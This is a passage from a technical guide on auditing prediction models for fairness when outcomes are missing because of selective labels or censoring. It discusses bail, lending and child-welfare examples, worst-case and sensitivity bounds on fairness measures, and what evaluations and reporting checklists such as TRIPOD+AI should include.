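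The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. This assumption could fail if, for example, a high money bail gave released defendants an extra reason to come back to court. Arnold and colleagues say that nobody can test the assumption directly, but they cite two studies in similar settings that found no separate effect of the bail amount.

Extending the curve to 100% is probably the weaker step. Some judges release 85% of defendants or more, but none releases everyone. The defendants whom even lenient judges want to detain could have a much higher misconduct rate than the curve implies. The researchers report similar results with several types of curve, which helps, but all the curves rely on data from the same judges.

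### Loan applicants whom the bank refused

Banks seldom assign applications to loan officers at random and publish the results, so research on lending usually relies on recorded features instead. The simplest practice is to train and test a model only on people who received loans. Credit scorers call this the "known good-bad" approach because these people are known to have been good or bad borrowers.

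In the Australian data that Coston and colleagues used, 2.0% of funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged areas submitted 21.7% of applications but received 19.7% of loans. The researchers compared ways of training a model when refused applicants have no outcome.

The researchers fitted a model of default to funded applicants and used it to predict the risk of everyone the bank had refused. One method kept the real outcomes of funded applicants and added predictions for the rest, while another used predicted risk for everyone. When the researchers tested the resulting credit scores on all applicants, both methods ranked people more accurately than every known good-bad model, and only one known good-bad model had a smaller gap between areas. Testing on funded applicants alone overstated the accuracy of the known good-bad models.

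The simulated loan decisions and defaults depended only on recorded features, so refused applicants had the same risk as funded applicants with the same features. Predicting their outcomes was therefore bound to work reasonably well. Real lending is harder in this respect, because loan officers may spot warning signs that aren't in the dataset. Good applicants may also go to a competitor, so outcomes can be missing for reasons other than refusal.

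The COMPAS data have a similar gap. They omit defendants who remained in jail, as Coston and colleagues point out, and contain neither features nor outcomes for them. An auditor can't fill in outcomes for people who aren't in the data, and the researchers proceeded without a correction.

### Calls that nobody investigates

Weighting and prediction both require known outcomes for some people of each kind, and these can be missing when experts agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If judges release none of these defendants, there are no known outcomes for this group to weight.

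The main example is the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. Staff decide which calls to "screen in" for investigation. The data cover 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014, with more than 800 variables for each referral. For screened-in calls, the outcome is whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. The evaluator has no outcome for the other calls.

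De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the staff where they are consistent. They predict the chance that staff will screen in each call for investigation. If the chance is below 5%, they record the outcome as "no placement". They can then weight the known outcomes of the remaining calls in the usual way, since those calls all had a reasonable chance of being investigated.

On the real data, this made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Few calls fell below 5%, and the model trained on investigated calls already gave them fairly low risks. The researchers then created a harder test by pretending that staff had screened out every call except those very likely to be screened in, and that none of the screened-out children needed placement. In this test, the model trained only on investigated calls failed badly on the screened-out ones. The failure appeared only when the researchers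 added the screened-out calls to a test set of investigated calls.

That test was designed so that the staff were right. In practice, they might consistently overlook one type of case, such as neglect in wealthy families. The method would then record all these children as safe, and a model that repeated the mistake would be scored as correct. If such families were more common in one group, the audit would also get the gap between groups wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, accept that agreement may reflect shared biases and that the recorded data can't show whether it does. They suggest checking for differences between demographic groups, which would be a warning sign but not proof.

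The later paper also questions the choice of outcome. A child can be in danger without needing to leave home, and a social worker's visit may reduce the danger, so an investigated child who stays at home might not have been safe without the visit. Because an investigation can change the outcome as well as reveal it, an evaluator has to say whether the model should predict what happens after an investigation or what would happen without one. The 2018 experiments show how selective labels can hide a bad model, but not how much those labels distort a fairness gap, because the experiments do not compare demographic groups.

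### How filled-in outcomes distort a gap

Filling in outcomes for refused people lets an evaluator calculate any measure for the whole population, but the result depends on how accurate the guesses are. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the error in three measures when a lender uses a model to predict the outcomes of the people it refused.

For the share of creditworthy people whom the lender accepts, the formula amounts to

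measured rate = true rate × (true number creditworthy) / (number counted as creditworthy).

Suppose two groups each have 500 creditworthy applicants, and the lender accepts 400 of them in each group. The true acceptance rate among creditworthy applicants is 80% in both. In one group, the model correctly identifies all 100 creditworthy applicants the lender refused, so the measured rate is 400/500 = 80%. In the other, it identifies only 40 of the 100, so the measured rate is 400/440 = 91%. The evaluator measures an 11-point gap between groups whose true rates are equal.

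The model gives the right answer here if it predicts the right number of people in each group, even if it picks the wrong individuals, because the lender refused all of them and they count only in the denominator. The right number would not be enough to audit a *new* model, which might approve some of the people the lender refused.

Missing these 60 people also lowers the group's apparent creditworthy share from 50% to 44%. It raises the lender's apparent accuracy by six points, because 60 wrongful refusals count as correct. Pessimistic guesses about a group can therefore make its members look less creditworthy while making the lender's treatment of them look better.

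This becomes dangerous when a lender trains its decision rule to shrink the measured gap, because its predictions for refused people can become biased in a way that shrinks the gap without treating anyone more fairly. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore control the prediction error separately. Their algorithm also accepts some doubtful applicants, so that accepted people don't become too different from refused ones and the lender keeps learning about both.

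The new algorithm was tested in a simulated lending market where repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Four standard methods, three of which included some way to limit unfairness, left true gaps of 30 to 41 points between the groups' acceptance rates among creditworthy people. The methods designed to limit this gap measured it only among accepted applicants, where it is always zero, so they had nothing to correct. The new algorithm left a gap of 3 points, compared with 5 for a method with access to every true outcome.

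Fairness was expensive in this simulation. The new algorithm started with 1,000 units of money and finished with about 1,250, compared with about 1,630 for the standard methods. In a simulation of school admissions, the new algorithm's gap was 12 points, the same as for the method with access to every outcome and well above the target of 5. All the simulations used invented rules for how people respond to decisions, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about any real lender.

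Accepting some people at random would supply the missing outcomes, as testing a random sample does for untested patients. Arnold and colleagues describe this as the ideal experiment. A bank could do it with small loans and treat the defaults as a research cost. A hotline could investigate a random sample of the calls it would otherwise screen out, although this would put some families through an unnecessary and intrusive visit. Releasing defendants whom judges consider dangerous would be much harder to defend, so researchers who study bail rely on differences between judges instead.

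## Bounding what cannot be corrected and reporting the result

When an evaluator can't trace the missing people and has no good reason to think they resemble the people with known outcomes, weighting is hard to defend. But the evaluator can still work out how low and how high each fairness measure could be.

### The extreme cases

In the two-group example, 410 of the 1,000 people in group B are censored, and the model flagged 109 of them. If none of those 109 had the event, the model made 171 correct flags out of 350, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.49. If all 109 had it, the PPV is 280/350 = 0.80. The true PPV must lie between these two values, whatever the reason for the censoring.

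The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) also depend on the 301 censored people whom the model didn't flag. Let a be the number of the 109 flagged people who had the event, and b the number of the 301 unflagged people who did. Then:

- PPV = (171 + a) / 350
- TPR = (171 + a) / (240 + a + b)
- FPR = (179 − a) / (760 − a − b)

TPR is lowest when the model missed as many events as possible (a = 0 and b = 301), and highest when a = 109 and b = 0.

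| Measure in B | True value | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.60 | 171/350 = 0.49 | 280/350 = 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.70 | 171/541 = 0.32 | 280/349 = 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 70/651 = 0.11 | 179/459 = 0.39 |

The range for PPV is 31 points wide because 31% of the flagged people have unknown outcomes. A larger study with the same share of missing outcomes would have an equally wide range. With 350 flagged people, sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.44 to 0.84.

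Every outcome in group A is known, and its PPV is 0.60. B's PPV could therefore be from 11 points lower than A's to 20 points higher. If A had the same censoring as B, the gap could be up to 31 points in either direction, because all of A's censored people and none of B's might have had the event, or the reverse.

Worst-case bounds are least helpful when events are rare. In the pooled heart studies, 13.1% of Black men were censored and the weighted ten-year event rate was 8.2%. The bounds on that rate run from about 8% to about 21%.

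### One assignment for every measure

Each censored person either had the event or didn't, so the same a and b must go into all three formulas. A TPR of 0.80 requires a = 109 and b = 0, which makes the FPR 0.11. The model therefore can't flag both 80% of people with the event and 39% of people without it, as the three ranges might suggest when read separately.

This matters for equalized odds, which requires both TPR and FPR to match across groups. If B's TPR is 0.70, the same as A's, then B's FPR must be between 0.12 and 0.24. That is at most four points above A's FPR, whereas the separate range for FPR included values up to 19 points above it.

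### Zhang and Weiss's floor and ceiling

Zhang and Weiss consider two extreme cases for concordance imparity, their measure of how differently a model ranks members of different groups. In the "floor" case, every censored person has the event when observation stops, and in the "ceiling" case, none of them ever has it. Suppose a group has P comparable pairs, of which the model orders C correctly. If the assumed outcomes add I comparable pairs, of which the model orders J correctly, the group's concordance changes from C / P to (C + J) / (P + I). Imparity stays the same if, within each group, the model orders the same fraction of new pairs correctly as old ones.

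The floor and ceiling cases do not bound the imparity. In the concordance example, which follows four people released from prison (Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan), the imparity between the women and the men is 13 points in the recorded data, zero in the floor case and 17 points in the ceiling case. But it is 33 points if Dan is re-arrested just after his record ends and Ben never is, because Ben has the highest risk score of the four.

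The floor and ceiling are calculated by assuming the same outcome for every censored person, but in the worst case their outcomes can differ. In group B, the TPR is 0.43 if all 410 censored people had the event and 0.71 if none did, but the full range is 0.32 to 0.80. Assuming the same outcome for everyone gives the true bounds only for PPV.

### Limiting how different the missing people can be

Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming that missing people are not *too* different from similar people with known outcomes. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop this approach for selective labels. For people with recorded features x, the true event rate is

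r(x) + m(x) × d(x),

where r(x) is the event rate among people with known outcomes, m(x) is the share with missing outcomes, and d(x) is the difference in event rates between the missing and the known. The evaluator sets limits on d(x). If d(x) is always zero, the missing people are just like the known ones. With no limits, the result is the worst-case bounds.

A simple limit is a multiplier, Γ. Setting Γ = 1.5 might mean that people with missing outcomes have the event between two thirds and one and a half times as often as people with known outcomes and the same features. Rambachan and colleagues tested these limits on simulated data in which about half of the outcomes were missing. The resulting bounds on the true positive rate were close together, at 0.50 and 0.54.

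The evaluator can then report the value of Γ at which a conclusion flips, and readers can decide whether so large a difference is plausible. But this value can be badly misleading if the evaluator starts from an estimate that drops the censored records. In B, 71% of flagged people with known outcomes had the event, so dropping the censored records puts B's PPV 11 points above A's 0.60. For B's PPV to fall to 0.60, no more than 39 of the 109 flagged people with missing outcomes, or 36%, can have had the event. The conclusion that B's PPV is higher therefore holds unless the missing people had the event at most about half as often as those with known outcomes.

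That sounds like a comfortable margin, but it is exactly what happened in B. Even random censoring leaves the missing people with a lower event rate, so an evaluator should measure departures from the weighted estimate. The weights imply that 39 of the 109 missing flagged people and 21 of the 301 missing unflagged people had the event. The fourth column below lets each of those numbers vary from half to double:

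| Measure in B | Dropped | Weighted | Half to double the weighted estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.27–0.36 | 0.24–0.65 |
| TPR | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63–0.76 | 0.32–0.80 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.11–0.39 |
| PPV | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.54–0.71 | 0.49–0.80 |

B's PPV would differ from A's by five points only if the missing flagged people in B had the event about 45% more often, or 45% less often, than the weights imply.

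The limit is still a judgement, and it can be too tight. In the heart patient example, 80% of the flagged patients who left group D needed an emergency admission, compared with 50% of those who stayed. The first rate is 1.6 times the second, so a limit of 1.5 would have excluded the true ratio.

### Getting a limit from other data

Rambachan and colleagues describe two ways to base the limits on evidence. One uses a related outcome that the evaluator can see for everyone. For example, a bank may not know whether the people it refused would have defaulted on its loan, but it may know whether they defaulted on a credit card. Suppose 4% of them did, and the two outcomes agree for 95% of funded applicants. If they also agree for 95% of refused applicants, between 1% and 9% of the refused would have defaulted on the loan.

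The other approach uses decision-makers who differ in leniency. Suppose one judge releases 90% of defendants and 32% of those released commit misconduct. They make up 29% of all her defendants. Nobody knows what the 10% she detained would have done, so the misconduct rate if she released everyone is between 29% and 39%. For a judge who releases 70% and sees misconduct in 28% of them, the range is wider, from 20% to 50%. If the court assigns cases at random, both judges see similar defendants, so the narrower range applies to both. This method gives only a range, but it avoids extending a curve to a judge who releases everyone, which was the weak step in the New York bail studies.

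### Credit scores under different limits

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2.0% of funded loans defaulted within five months. The other applicants had been refused or had turned the offer down. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

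They trained a credit score on funded applicants and compared its errors for people above and below the median income. With Γ = 1, the error was 0.169 for lower-income applicants and 0.136 for higher-income ones. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap at Γ = 1.69, so the errors can be equal only if some unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as they looked. This overlap pairs the highest possible error for higher-income applicants with the lowest for lower-income ones. Equal errors would therefore also require unfunded applicants with higher incomes to be much riskier than they looked, and those with lower incomes to be hardly any riskier.

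This gap is less clearly a problem with the score. The paper reports these figures as mean squared errors, but they look like the square roots of those errors, since predicting 2% for everybody would give a mean squared error of about 0.02. When defaults are this rare, squared error mostly reflects how common they are, so the gap may only show that lower-income borrowers default more often, at perhaps 2.9% against 1.9%.

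With Γ = 1, the score ranks applicants almost equally well in both income groups, with an AUC of 0.616 for lower-income applicants and 0.603 for higher-income ones. At Γ = 1.25, the ranges are 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653. These ranges are compatible with equal AUCs, but also with a gap of seven or eight points in either direction, so Rambachan and colleagues go too far when they say that the overlap rules out any disparity.

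### Why published bounds can look hopeless

Fawkes and colleagues get much wider ranges in *The Fragility of Fairness*. In their method, the evaluator draws a causal graph of how people come to be missing and sets an upper limit on the share of the population that is missing. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the graph and the data. The evaluator can add assumptions, such as a limit on wrong labels, without deriving a new formula each time.

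They trained 18 classifiers on each dataset, combining three types of model with six fairness constraints. In one test on the Adult income data, they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be unobserved. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds, the largest possible gap reached the measure's maximum value. This can happen when few people in a group have the event, because a few changed records can then determine the group's TPR.

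In their main experiments, Fawkes and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows nothing about the unobserved people, not even what the model predicted for them. Censored records provide more information, because they include the person's features and score. If the evaluator didn't know which of B's 410 missing people the model had flagged, the range for PPV would be 0.26 to 0.89 instead of 0.49 to 0.80. Fawkes and colleagues note that such information can tighten the bounds, and in a separate experiment on Dutch census data they let only the outcomes vary.

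They also found that the ranking of the measures by fragility differs between datasets. Predictive parity was clearly the most fragile on several, including Adult and COMPAS. On others, including data on German credit and law school admissions, gaps in the false negative rate and in the event rate among unflagged people tended to be more fragile. They advise starting with few assumptions and adding them one at a time, so that it is clear which one produces the result.

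### Whether another model would be better for both groups

Knowing the range for one model isn't enough to decide whether an organisation should replace it. Under American employment law, a selection practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies how to look for such alternatives when some outcomes are missing. A model's results are on the paper's fairness-accuracy frontier if no other model does at least as well on three measures (errors in one group, errors in the other and the fairness gap) and better on at least one.

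The same missing outcomes affect the current model and every alternative. Calculating a separate range for each model would discard most of the information in the data, because two models usually give the same result for most people, and a missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison where their results match.

Suppose a rival model removes 50 of the current model's flags in each group, so the groups' shares of flagged people stay equal. Of the 50 people in group B who lose their flags, 30 are known to be event-free, 5 are known to have had the event and 15 are censored. Among those with known outcomes, the rival corrects 30 mistakes and makes 5 new ones. At worst, all 15 censored people had the event, and the rival makes 15 more mistakes. It would still make at least 10 fewer mistakes in group B than the current model, even though neither model's total is known. If 25 or more of the people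 whose flags it removed were censored, an improvement would not be guaranteed.

Liu and colleagues prove that the current model is hardest for any rival to beat, in both groups at once, when it was right about every person whose outcome is missing. The evaluator therefore needs to check only that case. If some rival beats the current model there, the method constructs one model that makes fewer errors in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the fairness gap. If none does, the current model could be on the frontier, though the data don't prove that it is.

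So far the result covers only overall error and demographic parity, not PPV or TPR. It also requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of person, a condition that fails where judges never release people on a certain charge. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and its software and applications to real data are still in development.

### What an evaluation should publish

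A reader can't reconstruct any of these ranges without a few numbers that evaluators often leave out. For each group, an evaluation should report:

1. How many people the model scored, and how many each analysis left out, by reason. The end of the study, a move to another state, a death and a decision to detain someone need separate rows, because they call for different assumptions.
2. The horizon, the dates of entry, the date the records end, and the share of people who would still be under observation at the horizon. Average follow-up is harder to interpret, since a group with many early events can have a short average without losing anyone.
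3. The event rate in the analysed sample beside the Kaplan–Meier rate, or the cumulative incidence if many people die of something else.
4. The number of flagged and unflagged people with missing outcomes. With the known counts, these are enough for anyone to calculate worst-case bounds.
5. Each fairness measure with censored records dropped, weighted and bounded, along with the gap between groups and how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion.

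The results computed without the censored records are worth reporting even when the evaluator doesn't believe them. Older evaluations often report only these results, and comparing them with the weighted results shows how much the treatment of missing outcomes matters. If the two agree and the weights are credible, there is probably little reason to argue over censoring. The bounds may still be wide, and an evaluator should say so and report them even if they look inconclusive.

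### Warning signs

When an evaluation leaves these numbers out, a reader can often do a rough check by dividing the number of observed events by the number of people the model scored. For ProPublica's COMPAS data, this gives a rate of about 31%, compared with 45% in the two-year file. A difference this large shows that the result depends heavily on the people left out, though it doesn't establish the true rate.

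A horizon longer than the average follow-up, as in some of the PREVENT audits, is another reason to suspect that an evaluation dropped censored records. Such an evaluation should mention a survival method or weights. Phrases such as "patients with complete follow-up" are also worth checking, because they may describe the sample with known outcomes.

Readers cannot detect the errors that pooled or capped weights can cause in one group if an evaluation reports only the overall share of censored records. Unequal censoring may explain why PPV differs between groups when FPR and TPR hardly do, but a real difference in event rates produces the same pattern.

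### What the reporting standards require

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for studies of prediction models in medicine, with 27 items divided into 52 subitems. Several apply to censored records. Researchers should give the end date of follow-up where it applies, define the time horizon, explain how they handled missing data and give reasons for omitting any. They should also describe the flow of participants, summarise follow-up time, and report the number of people and events in each analysis.

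Under the checklist, researchers should also report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, what they did to address fairness, and how the model performed in key subgroups, with confidence intervals. Their table of characteristics, which includes follow-up time and missing data, should show differences between demographic groups.

But none of the checklist's 52 items mentions censoring. Researchers could drop every censored record and still satisfy the item on missing data by reporting that they did so and why. The checklist also doesn't require them to report exclusions by group and reason, or results under more than one assumption. Collins and colleagues say that the checklist covers how to report a study and doesn't prescribe how to carry one out.

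They refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, and its successor, PROBAST+AI, for judging the quality of a study. The original PROBAST addresses this problem more directly, with questions on whether the analysis included all enrolled participants and whether it dealt properly with complications such as censoring and competing risks. PROBAST+AI has 18 questions for assessing a model's evaluation, covering the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

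Reviews that apply the TRIPOD+AI checklist find large gaps in reporting. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* (2025) found that 26 of 50 studies didn't report whether any data were missing or how they handled missing data, and 34 didn't describe participants as fully as the checklist requires. This is poor reporting for mortality models, which depend on follow-up. But most of these studies probably predate the checklist, and its item on participants combines several requirements, so a study could fail it for reasons unrelated to follow-up.

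Reporting on fairness seems to be worse, although the evidence comes from small reviews. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* (2026) covers seven studies. Six met the item on missing data, but none described known health inequalities between groups. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (2026) covers nine studies of models that read pathology reports, a task that doesn't involve follow-up. One study fully reported its approach to fairness, and six reported nothing.

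These reviews score missing data and fairness as separate items, so a study can pass both without reporting whether one group lost more people than another. No review seems to have measured how often fairness evaluations report censored records by group, or how often they drop them.
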